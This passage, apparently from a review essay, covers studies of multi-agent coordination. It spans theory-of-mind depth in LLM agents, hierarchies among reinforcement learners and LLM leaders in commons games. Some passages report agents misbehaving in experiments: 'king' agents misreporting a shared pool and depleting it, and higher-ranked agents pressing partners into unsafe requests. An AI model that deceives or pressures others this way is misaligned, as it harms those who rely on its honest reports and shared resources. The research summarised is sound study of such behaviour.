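An agent can also fail by reasoning at the wrong depth for its partner. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to build agents with theory of mind of orders 0, 1 and 2, and ran every pairing 30 times on tasks where both agents receive the same reward.

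In the first task, a repeated matrix game, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each earns 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The game lasts 15 rounds, so each agent's maximum score is 75 points. Each episode starts with matching choices, for example with both agents on A. In one version, an agent sees only its partner's last move. An order-0 agent responds to that move by switching to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays on A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

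The pair succeeds only if one agent switches and the other stays. Two order-1 agents stay on A for the whole game, while two order-0 agents switch back and forth together. An order-2 agent moves like an order-0 agent here, so pairing one with the other also fails. The pairs that succeed are those whose orders differ by exactly one, which Mu and colleagues call aligned.

In the second version of the matrix game, agents see how often their partner has chosen each option. In the two navigation tasks, agents on a small grid must each reach their own target without colliding or swapping places. The second grid is narrower, so one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. The last task is to cook and deliver a soup in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen.

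| Task | Measure | Aligned pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, last move visible | Points out of 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Matrix game, past counts visible | Points out of 75 | 75 | 0–22 |
| Navigation 1 | Steps, limit 30 | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Navigation 2 | Steps, limit 30 | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked | Steps, limit 100 | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

The ranges cover the averages of the different pairings, and a failed run counts as the full limit. In the matrix game, two players choosing at random would average 37.5 points, so agents whose reasoning depths did not fit together did worse than chance.

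The adaptive agent tries to find the right depth during play. It simulates a partner of each order, compares the predictions with what the partner actually does, and responds to the prediction from the order it selects. One version, Follow-the-Leader, uses the order with the fewest wrong predictions so far. The other, Hedge, gives each order a weight, cuts that weight to 37% after every wrong prediction, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights.

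| Task | Follow-the-Leader with fixed partners | Two Follow-the-Leader agents | Hedge with fixed partners | Two Hedge agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, last move visible | 70–75 | 0 | 70–73.3 | 68.2 |
| Matrix game, past counts visible | 70–75 | 0 | 70.2–73 | 64.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 5.9–7.8 | 20.9 | 6.0–8.2 | 7.6 |
| Navigation 2 | 7.0–10.5 | 27.2 | 8.1–10.1 | 8.6 |
| Overcooked | 43.5–52.2 | 51.2 | 46.0–57.6 | 50.5 |

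Both versions did nearly as well with partners of fixed order as an aligned agent would. But two Follow-the-Leader agents scored nothing together in the matrix game, because they inferred the same thing from the same history and so made the same move. Two Hedge agents can diverge because Hedge makes random choices, much as chance led the order-2 agents of Devaine and colleagues to form different beliefs about each other.

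The adaptive agent also adjusted to partners that were not language models. When different types of agent played Overcooked together, including a simple planning program and a reinforcement learner, the adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps on average and the fixed-order agents took 56 to 65. The adaptive agent mostly classed the planning program and the reinforcement learner as order 0. It assigns an order even to a program that has no theory of mind, so its estimate is best read as a summary of how the partner behaves.

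Alignment matters less when many combinations of actions work and when agents behave more randomly. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game, so that two options always differed from the partner's move. They also made the model's output more random. In the version where agents saw only the last move, misaligned pairs then scored 40.5 to 66 points and aligned pairs scored 46.5 to 74. Random choice would average 50. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

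### When agents hold different information

In those tasks, both agents could see everything relevant except each other's next move. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams whose agents know different things. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, most for three agents. Each agent is barred from some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet a picture frame belongs in while another knows where the frame is. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right state. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what their teammates know.

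A coding agent writes the tasks, using earlier ones as examples. For the standard set, 80% of the examples were tasks that other models had failed, and for the hard set 90%. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved ("acts") and of questions answered correctly ("answers"):

| Model | Standard: acts | Standard: answers | Hard: acts | Hard: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
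| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Each model attempted every task three times. Gemini Flash solved 22.5% of the standard tasks on all three attempts, but no model did this for any hard task. The figures for the last three models are slightly too low because their missing runs count as failures.

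Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. Results on the hard tasks support this. On the standard tasks, however, the seven models average about 19% for both acting and answering, and both Gemini models act better than they answer. Answers were also much better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the two sets differ in more than difficulty. Part of the gap between answering and acting on the hard tasks probably arises because that set was designed around failures to act. Stronger models released since then may do better, particularly because the examples came from the failures of a few models.

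Of 40 failures that the researchers examined by hand, 37 involved mistakes about who knew or could do what. In cooperative tasks, the usual problem was that a needed fact did not reach the right partner in time. In one task, an agent knew that the picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but worked on its own jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third agent there. By the time the correct number arrived, the episode was nearly over.

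In mixed-motive tasks, where agents also have private goals, an agent must judge whether to share a fact. One team had to leave the fridge open, but two of its members privately needed it closed. Both revealed this in their first messages, so their teammates could have blocked them. In another task, an agent announced that it would close the fridge, then did, ruining the shared goal. This may have been a poor tactic, but it is weak evidence of poor understanding, because the agent's private goal required it to close the fridge. Private goals did not always lower success. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro solved 53% of the cooperative tasks and 22% of the mixed-motive ones, but on the hard tasks four of the seven models did slightly better when motives were mixed.

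### Partner modelling, more computation or a better plan?

Agents with theory of mind usually also get more steps of reasoning, but this doesn't seem to explain their success. A pair of order-2 agents reasons more than an order-0 agent with an order-1 partner, yet does far worse. *TOM2VEC* also tested an untrained agent that reasoned three times and took the majority choice. It scored 98.7 in Overcooked, compared with 106.7 for the agent with vectors, whose answers took only about 10% longer than a single ordinary answer. The two methods tied at 88% on a version of the Sally-Anne test, which also suggests that answering questions about beliefs is a poor predictor of cooperation.

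Training an agent to describe its partner's reasoning in words gave 97.6, so training on the partner's thoughts was not enough by itself either. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not include the stricter control of training ten vectors on something unrelated to the partner.

The evidence from *Hypothetical Minds* is less clear. The closest baseline had the same prompts and planning steps but no theory-of-mind module, so it also made fewer calls to the model. Episodes that cost more than $10 went worse on average, but mainly because an agent that has found a good hypothesis stops testing others, which makes its episode cost less.

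*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found that prompting agents to consider the other players moved groups closer to the best joint outcome, while prompting them to think step by step had no effect. General reasoning can even reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared agents that explained their choices with agents that gave only a move. In a trust game with a long record of past play, explaining lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation by 93 percentage points. That was the model's worst case, and in simpler games some models always cooperated whether or not they explained their choices.

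Agents may also succeed because someone else has done the planning. Juneja and colleagues tested this by letting the private information include instructions such as whom to ask and what to pass on. The average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow the instructions without working out what their partners knew. A separate control gave every agent all the information. The benchmark kept only tasks that agents could solve under that control, so that failures would not just reflect trouble with finding or moving objects.

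*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) reports a larger effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. On one task, no prompt-based method exceeded 20% accuracy. Accuracy reached 100% when a search program computed the players' beliefs and gave the model a ranked shortlist of moves. Because the program did most of the reasoning about other players, this result is not evidence that the model can do that reasoning itself.

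Where agents are alike and share a goal, a common plan may replace theory of mind. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of agent, giving both the same information and one model call per step. One type predicted its teammates' moves and responded to them. The other worked out from the scene how the team should divide the job, then took the part that matched its own role. The predicting agents solved 71.1% of tasks, and the agents that divided the job solved 99.6%. Predictions of a teammate's choice were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to pick the same target, which they could do without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to pick different targets.

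This works because identical agents tend to make the same plan. Agents that reason differently might not, and agents with conflicting interests might have no reason to follow it. The roles were simple public labels, such as "Leader" and "Follower", which did not help on their own. Without a rule for using the labels to divide the work, and with no randomness in their choices, the agents kept colliding and never completed a task that required them to split up.

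## How does a status hierarchy form among learning agents, and what does it do to conflict?

Identical agents come into conflict when nothing determines which of them should yield. Many animals settle this by rank. A dominance relationship is a stable pattern in which one of two individuals presses its claim and the other yields. A status hierarchy is the pattern of these relationships across a group. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) found that learning agents develop hierarchies without being programmed to. In the paper's game, a hierarchy prevents damaging fights and raises the group's total payoff, but it leaves the lowest-ranked agent worse off than it would be without one.

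### Pecking orders in animals

The zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described pecking orders among captive chickens in 1922. Researchers have since converged on a definition of dominance based on conflicts with lopsided outcomes, according to *The centennial of the pecking order*. Rank is useful because animals may fight while they establish a hierarchy but can resolve conflicts without fighting afterwards, according to the review *Game theory in biology*.

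Hierarchies can form through winner and loser effects. An animal that wins a fight becomes more likely to win the next one, even against an unfamiliar opponent, and an animal that loses becomes more likely to lose again, so small early differences can grow.

Forming a hierarchy doesn't require animals to know much about each other. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, analysed records of aggression in 172 groups from 85 species. In 77% of the groups, the simple rule of attacking anyone of lower rank could have produced the pattern of aggression. They also simulated groups of ten in which each individual had only its own record of wins and losses and could not tell its opponents apart. Most of these groups produced the same pattern.

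Rank also does not have to reflect strength. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes earlier models by van Doorn and co-workers in which all individuals are equally able and dominance is purely a convention. In one of the stable outcomes, the loser of a fight takes the higher position.

### Simulated animals and human players

Around 2000, Charlotte Hemelrijk developed DomWorld, a simulation of primate groups in which hierarchies form without central control. Each agent follows fixed rules for when to attack and when to flee. As Rachum and colleagues point out, these agents do not try to maximise a reward.

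Olof Leimar's SocDom (2021) added reinforcement learning and simulated evolution of the learners' traits. In a successor model, *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022), individuals learn how aggressive to be from rewards and penalties that depend on relative fighting ability. A related model, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, includes a trait for how strongly an individual generalises from one opponent to others. This trait matters for winner and loser effects because an animal that treated every opponent separately would carry nothing over from one opponent to the next.

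People form hierarchies under similar conditions. *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict* (Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the laboratory with the Hierarchy Contest Game, a version of Chicken in which players differ in ability. Players knew how ability was distributed in their group, and the experimenters varied whether players also knew their own ability and their partner's history of conflicts. Conflicts revealed who was strong, and this information reduced later conflict. According to *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, which reports a later experiment, hierarchies emerged in the earlier experiment when players' reputations could spread.

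In the Hierarchy Contest Game, players learn about their opponent's strength by fighting. Rachum and colleagues removed this feature by making all agents equally strong.

### Six equal agents

Their game is called Chicken Coop. In each round, six agents split into three random pairs and play Chicken once. An agent sees only its opponent's identity, a number, and then either fights or yields. The payoffs are:

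| Chicken Coop | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Fight** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm updated after every 512 rounds to increase that agent's payoff. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations and never mixed them during training.

Two equal agents can end up in unequal roles because of the payoffs. Fighting is better against an opponent that fights less than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time, and yielding is better against one that fights more often. Suppose A happens to fight B 40% of the time and B fights A 36% of the time. A expects −0.40 from fighting and −0.72 from yielding, so it learns to fight more. B expects −1.00 from fighting and −0.80 from yielding, so it learns to yield more. The gap widens until A always fights and B always yields.

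Rachum and colleagues measured this with two quantities. An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it fights. The rapport between two agents, which has nothing to do with friendliness, is the difference in their aggressiveness towards each other:

rapport = |A's aggressiveness towards B − B's aggressiveness towards A|

If A fights B 90% of the time and B fights A 10% of the time, their rapport is 0.8. Rachum and colleagues counted any rapport above 0.55 as a dominance relationship.

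All 300 populations settled into a hierarchy. They produced 248 distinct hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The other 231 were linear, with every agent dominating all those ranked below it.

Such a high share of linear hierarchies would be very unlikely by chance. Six agents form 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. Only 720 of them, about 2%, are linear. If chance decided each pair independently, about 7 of the 300 populations would have linear hierarchies.

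Which linear order a population reaches seems arbitrary. Drawing 300 times at random from the 720 linear orders would give about 245 different ones, close to the number the populations produced.

Rachum and colleagues did not test why the hierarchies were linear. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all its opponents. Learning to fight one opponent probably makes it a little more inclined to fight the others, which amounts to a winner effect.

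Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with real animals. In the simulated populations and in 14 groups of hens, individuals tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. In groups of 12 mice and groups of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. The resemblance to mice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make it as close as possible. Middle ranks also have close rivals above and below them, which gives them more ways to end up in a cycle.

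The stability of these hierarchies depends on slow learning. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

### Recognising opponents

Rachum and colleagues tested whether agents need to know whom they face by sometimes replacing the opponent's identifying number with a random one. They tried 11 levels of accuracy, from never reliable to always correct, and trained ten populations at each. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the higher their rapport. Identifying opponents let these agents avoid fights, whereas earlier experiments found that identifying a partner can hinder cooperation.

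In simulations by Hobson and colleagues, hierarchies did form among individuals that could not recognise each other, but each fight there produced a winner and a loser. In Chicken, two agents that both fight get −10 each and nobody wins, so they avoid this penalty only if one gives way.

An agent that cannot recognise anyone has to treat all opponents alike. The payoffs then allow a stable arrangement in which two of the six agents always fight and the other four always yield. A fighter meets the other fighter in one round out of five and averages 2 points per round. A yielder meets a fighter in two rounds out of five and averages −0.8. The group averages 0.13, compared with 1.5 in a hierarchy where every pair has settled who yields, so recognition raises the average by about 1.4 points per agent per round in this example.

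### Passing a hierarchy on

A hierarchy can also outlast most of its members. Rachum and colleagues replaced some agents in a trained population with untrained ones, then trained the newcomers. They measured what share of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

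Rachum and colleagues explain that each experienced agent has learned part of the hierarchy and enforces it. An experienced agent keeps fighting any agent with a number it used to dominate, so a newcomer with one of those numbers gets −10 whenever it resists. This explains how newcomers learn their place relative to the experienced agents, but the 80% refers only to relationships between newcomers.

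Generalisation could fill this gap. Suppose the experienced agents held ranks 2 and 5. Both yield to the newcomer in rank 1 and fight the newcomer in rank 6. The agent in rank 2 fights the newcomers in ranks 3 and 4, while the agent in rank 5 yields to them. If newcomers become more aggressive in general when others yield to them, the newcomer in rank 1 will dominate the other three newcomers, and the newcomer in rank 6 will yield to the other three. That restores five of the six relationships among the newcomers and leaves only the one between ranks 3 and 4 to chance.

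The same reasoning applies to other combinations. Two newcomers recreate their old relationship if an experienced agent ranks between them, and otherwise settle it at random. Averaging over all possible ranks for the two experienced agents gives a predicted median match of five out of six relationships, or 83%. This is close to the observed 80%, although the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

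Whatever the mechanism, newcomers inherit advantages and disadvantages unrelated to their abilities. An agent that receives the lowest-ranked number tends to end up at the bottom because the previous agent with that number was there.

### What rank is worth, and to whom

Without rank, in the symmetric equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each fights with probability 5/13. Both agents fight in about 15% of meetings, and each gets an average payoff of −10/13, or about −0.77. Two agents in a dominance relationship never both fight. One gets 5 and the other −2, so their combined payoff is 3, compared with −1.54 without rank.

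In a linear hierarchy of six, each agent meets each of the other five equally often. An agent that dominates *k* of them and yields to the rest averages:

(5*k* − 2(5 − *k*))/5 = (7*k* − 10)/5

| Rank | Agents dominated | Average payoff | Gain over no rank (−0.77) | Gain over taking turns (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.77 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.37 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.97 | 0.7 |
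| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.57 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.17 | −2.1 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.23 | −3.5 |

Five of the six agents do better with the hierarchy than without it, although the fifth gains very little. The lowest agent does worse, getting exactly what any agent can guarantee itself by always yielding, whatever the others do.

Resistance could benefit the lowest agent only if it changed an opponent's behaviour. The agent scores 8 points fewer in each round of fighting (−10 instead of −2), but would score 7 points more in every later meeting with that opponent if it reversed their relationship. The dominant agent also loses by continuing to fight, so the result depends on which of them gives in first. Rachum and colleagues suggest that opponent-shaping agents, which take others' learning into account, might fight for rank this way. Such agents might bring back the fights that rank had prevented.

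If each pair took turns at fighting and yielding, every agent would average (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 points, the same as the average across the hierarchy. The group's higher total therefore comes entirely from avoiding fights. Compared with taking turns, the hierarchy moves points from the bottom three agents to the top three without raising the total.

The benefit to the group also depends on what happens when both agents yield. In Chicken Coop they get nothing, as if both walked away from the food. But animals sometimes share a resource without any outward conflict, as Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, note. Sharing can be represented by a higher payoff when both yield, with the other payoffs unchanged:

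| Payoff to each agent if both yield | Average without rank | Average with rank | Average if all always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Chicken Coop) | −0.77 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 1.5 | 4 |

When two agents that both yield get 2 each, the group still earns more with a hierarchy than at the equilibrium without rank, but it would earn even more if everyone yielded. Three of the six agents are worse off than they would be without rank. When both get 4, the group earns less with a hierarchy than without rank, even though agents without rank sometimes fight. The hierarchy starts to lower the group's total at a payoff of about 2.6 each. Above that, fights are rare without rank, and the hierarchy mainly stops agents from sharing.

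All of these games are still Chicken, so agents could settle into a hierarchy in any of them. An observer can infer little from whether a hierarchy forms about whether it is good for the group. Universal yielding, though, is always fragile in Chicken.

### Why not take turns?

The Chicken Coop agents could not have learned to take turns, because they saw only their opponent's number, with no record of who yielded last time and no clock. The experiment therefore does not show that learning agents prefer rank to turn-taking.

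People can learn to take turns getting the larger reward. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) with a game called Battle of the Exes. Two players get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, one gets more than the other. Players took turns much more often when they could see each other moving towards an option before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

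Simple learning agents did much worse when Papadopoulos and colleagues tested them in groups of two to ten. In their game, an agent that goes for a jar of honey alone gets the full reward. If several agents go for it, each gets a small share, and if all of them do, nobody gets anything. The best solution is for the agents to take turns. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation.

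Papadopoulos and colleagues developed six measures of alternation, and the trained agents scored worse than agents acting at random on all of them. The trained agents' scores on the usual fairness measures often exceeded 0.9 out of 1, but those measures average rewards over time and ignore their order. On one of the six alternation measures, agents without memory of earlier rounds scored 20% below random in pairs and 92% below in groups of ten. Agents with memory still scored 76% below random in groups of five and 10% below in groups of ten.

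These learners are very basic, so more capable ones may well learn to alternate. Small changes can also help. In the two-player game, *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) found that turn-taking appeared sooner and more often when agents were loss-averse, although some pairs stayed stuck choosing the same option.

Alternation seems harder to learn than rank because it depends on timing. *How individuals learn to take turns*, a study of people and simulated learners choosing between two routes, notes that coordinated alternation requires almost deterministic behaviour. Learning agents regularly try random actions to explore. If two agents decide whose turn it is from the last round, one such action can disrupt the sequence. In a hierarchy, each agent has a fixed response to each opponent, so the pair can return to its usual roles in the next round.

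### Rank where there is work to do

Agents in Chicken Coop decide only whether to fight or yield, so the experiment cannot show whether rank helps a group with joint tasks such as building, searching or planning. Rachum and colleagues propose giving such agents real tasks to work on together. They hypothesise that people would recognise their own social reasoning in the agents' decisions, and so find those decisions easier to understand and correct.

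One of the researchers, Bill Tomlinson, had argued for rank in software much earlier. In *How Is an Agent Like a Wolf?*, he, Blumberg and Rhodes proposed that rank could shorten negotiations between agents that have dealt with each other before, encourage alliances, and make systems easier for people to understand. An agent would need a record of its relationships, a way to signal how it sees them, and goals that make it compete with others.

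The main example from Tomlinson and colleagues concerns access to shared files. Agent A has a priority of 0.9, B has 0.8 and C has 0.7. B and C can use the files at the same time, but neither can share them with A. A strict ranking would let A go first and make B and C wait. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest it may be more efficient for B and C to go first, since their combined priority exceeds A's. They compare this to two lower-ranking wolves that join to drive the alpha wolf from a carcass. A fixed ranking can settle a dispute quickly but poorly, because it doesn't account for which agents work well together.

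Wolves also retest their ranks occasionally, for example when a young wolf matures or an injury weakens the leader. Software agents would need to do something similar if their abilities changed. Tomlinson and colleagues propose these ideas but report no experiment.

Later simulations include joint work but don't settle whether hierarchy helps it. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) simulates agents that gather food in groups of three, with one acting as speaker. Stable hierarchies formed reliably only when random mutations between generations were large enough, while differences in the first generation mattered mainly early on. But these agents inherit a fixed ability and do not learn. The rules also favour the most able agents as speakers and give them larger shares of the food, so the resulting inequality is partly built into the model. The paper's measure of hierarchy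 tracks how consistently influence flows in one direction and does not show how much food a group finds.

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) studies trained agents that share a goal. It calculates how much each agent's action would change if another agent's situation changed slightly. An agent counts as a leader if the others respond to it more than it responds to them. This hierarchy differs from a pecking order because a leader need not take anything from its followers.

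Language-model agents can acquire rank from a label alone, without any conflict. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rate the sentiment of film reviews. Barkett then told both copies that one was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", showed them each other's ratings, and let them revise their own. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%.

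The labels had a different effect when the models differed in ability. When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials when it was the junior, and the stronger one in 37%. When the weaker model was the senior, both deferred about 75% of the time, so swapping the labels did not reverse the pattern. Two agents that each adopt the other's opinion avoid a dispute without deciding who is right.

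A higher-ranking agent can also misuse the deference it receives. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher. One agent then tried to persuade the other or made an unsafe request that the other should refuse. All six models were more persuasive in the higher-ranking role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and got the other agent to comply with unsafe requests more often, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 5.2% when the lower-ranking agent asked to 7.4% when the higher-ranking one did.

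These effects are small, and some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the effects to models copying the dynamics of human conversations. The higher-ranking agents could not punish a refusal, so their title alone made some of their partners comply.

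## Does putting one agent in charge help or harm the group?

Rules can give an agent formal authority, for example to take more of a resource, set a policy or fine the others. Unlike the pecking orders in Chicken Coop, this kind of hierarchy does not have to arise from conflict.

Three studies from 2026 put one language-model agent in charge of a group, and their main results seem to disagree. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) found that groups usually depleted a shared resource once one agent could take as much as it wanted. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that groups sharing a lake caught more fish and lasted longer with an elected leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found more cooperation under a manager who could punish and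 reward. However, it also found that agents made more private deals over the manager's job once it came with a salary.

One explanation is that the leaders differed in what they could do, in how much the others could see, and in whether the group could replace them. The evidence is strongest for the first. But the groups also differed in how well they managed without a leader, and the leaders differed in how much weight they gave the group's interests. Both of these differences had large effects.

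### A commons with a boss or a king

Two of the studies build on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a common-pool resource, such as a fishing lake, and decide each month how much to take. All agents have the same role and rights. According to Borah, few models sustained the resource, mostly because the agents did not think through the long-term effects of their harvests. Faulkner and colleagues added elections to GovSim, and Borah adapted its length and measures for a game with unequal roles.

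The unequal roles come from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment in which groups of four people shared a pool of $120 in a game that each group played once. In the equal version, all four chose how much to take at the same time, up to $30 each. In the boss version, three chose first, and the boss chose after seeing their choices, with the same $30 limit. A king also chose last but could take everything that remained.

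Each player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left in the pool. If a player left $3 in the pool, each of the four players therefore earned 75 cents from it, or $3 in total. A player who took the $3 instead earned $1 from it, which was 25 cents more for that player but $2 less for the group.

According to Borah, the human kings took an average of $18.16 from a pool that was common property from the start. Kings took only 63 cents in a version with equivalent payoffs, where the money started in private hands and players chose how much to put into a group fund.

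Borah's simulation, SovSim, repeats the commons game for up to 12 rounds with four copies of the same language model. Whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. A full pool therefore recovers completely as long as the group takes no more than $60, or $15 each. The table compares such a round with the two rounds that groups of Llama-3.3-70B played under a king:

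| Round | Pool | Each peasant takes | King takes | Left | Each peasant earns | King earns | Next pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable | 120 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama, round 1 | 120 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 8.75 | 23.75 | 30 |
| Llama, round 2 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Taking $45 more than its share earned the king only $3.75 more in the first round. The pool collapsed a round later, leaving the king with $24.50 and each peasant with $12.50. If all four had kept taking $15, the king and each peasant would have earned $240 over 12 rounds.

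### Which groups survived

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs per condition. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. In the last column, the king also told the peasants how much was in the pool and could give a false figure.

| Model | No leader | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
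| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All runs, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

For the first six models, the survival rate fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king and 87% with a king who could misreport the pool. Across all eleven models, it fell by 35%, 73% and 87%.

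Five runs is a small sample, and the runs were often not independent, because Borah set the models to choose the most likely output every time and some of them played almost the same game in each run. The overall pattern is still clear. In a statistical analysis of the first six models, compared with groups without a leader, groups with a boss lasted 3.2 fewer rounds and groups with a king lasted 6.9 fewer.

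The exceptions show that a king does not have to ruin the commons. GPT-4o's kings usually held back until the last round, when saving for the future no longer mattered, and then took about $75. On average, Gemini-3.1-Flash's kings took only 15% of what the peasants left.

A limit on the leader's harvest helps because the others can then protect the pool by taking less. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, but the workers took only about $9 each, so the total stayed below $60 and the pool stayed full. At those harvests the boss earns $25.75 per round and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 each when everyone takes $15. The group's total rises from $80 to $82, but the three workers are worse off. Peasants cannot protect the pool this way from a king who takes everything they leave.

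Even a boss lowered survival in five of the eleven models, although it had the same limit as the workers and differed only in moving last and seeing what they had taken. Part of the harm may come from what agents expect of a leader. In the agents' explanations from the king's game, Borah found that peasants run by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum. Yet o3's kings took only $12.60 on average in the first round, less than the human kings did. Over the whole game, o3's peasants took more than an equal sustainable share in 68% of their choices, and its kings did so in 56%. These peasants were modelling the king's behaviour, but their suspicion gave them a reason to use up the pool first.

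Other models failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini's kings chose the harvest that would yield the most in the current round and ignored later rounds. Llama's agents tried to be moderate but did not cut their harvests enough as the pool shrank. Both models could do the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable harvest, yet its groups collapsed in the first round under a king. Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results barely changed, so the agents were not just playing a greedy king.

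Kings from the first six models gave a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Their instructions allowed false figures, so this shows that they were willing to use an advantage the game offered, not that they lied spontaneously. Most of them understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less. The pool was already short-lived, and misreporting did not clearly shorten its life further, but the king took a larger share of what remained and payoffs became less equal.

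### Leaders who propose but cannot enforce

In AgentElect, the simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, eight agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Leaders have no special right to the fish, and each agent can take any amount every month. The remaining stock then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3. The game lasts six months, or until fewer than 5 tons are left.

In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates. Each month the candidates propose policies, such as a quota of 5 tons per person, and the other four agents vote. Everyone then fishes in private. The winner sees the true catches, writes a report on them and opens a discussion. Leaders can announce penalties for overfishing, but the simulation does not enforce them. Leaders can also write false reports, though the others may find out when the true figures become available.

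Altruistic candidates are instructed to put the group first, prosocial ones to value both their own payoff and the group's, individualistic ones to care about their own payoff, and competitive ones to do better than everyone else. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most votes, while competitive ones often received none.

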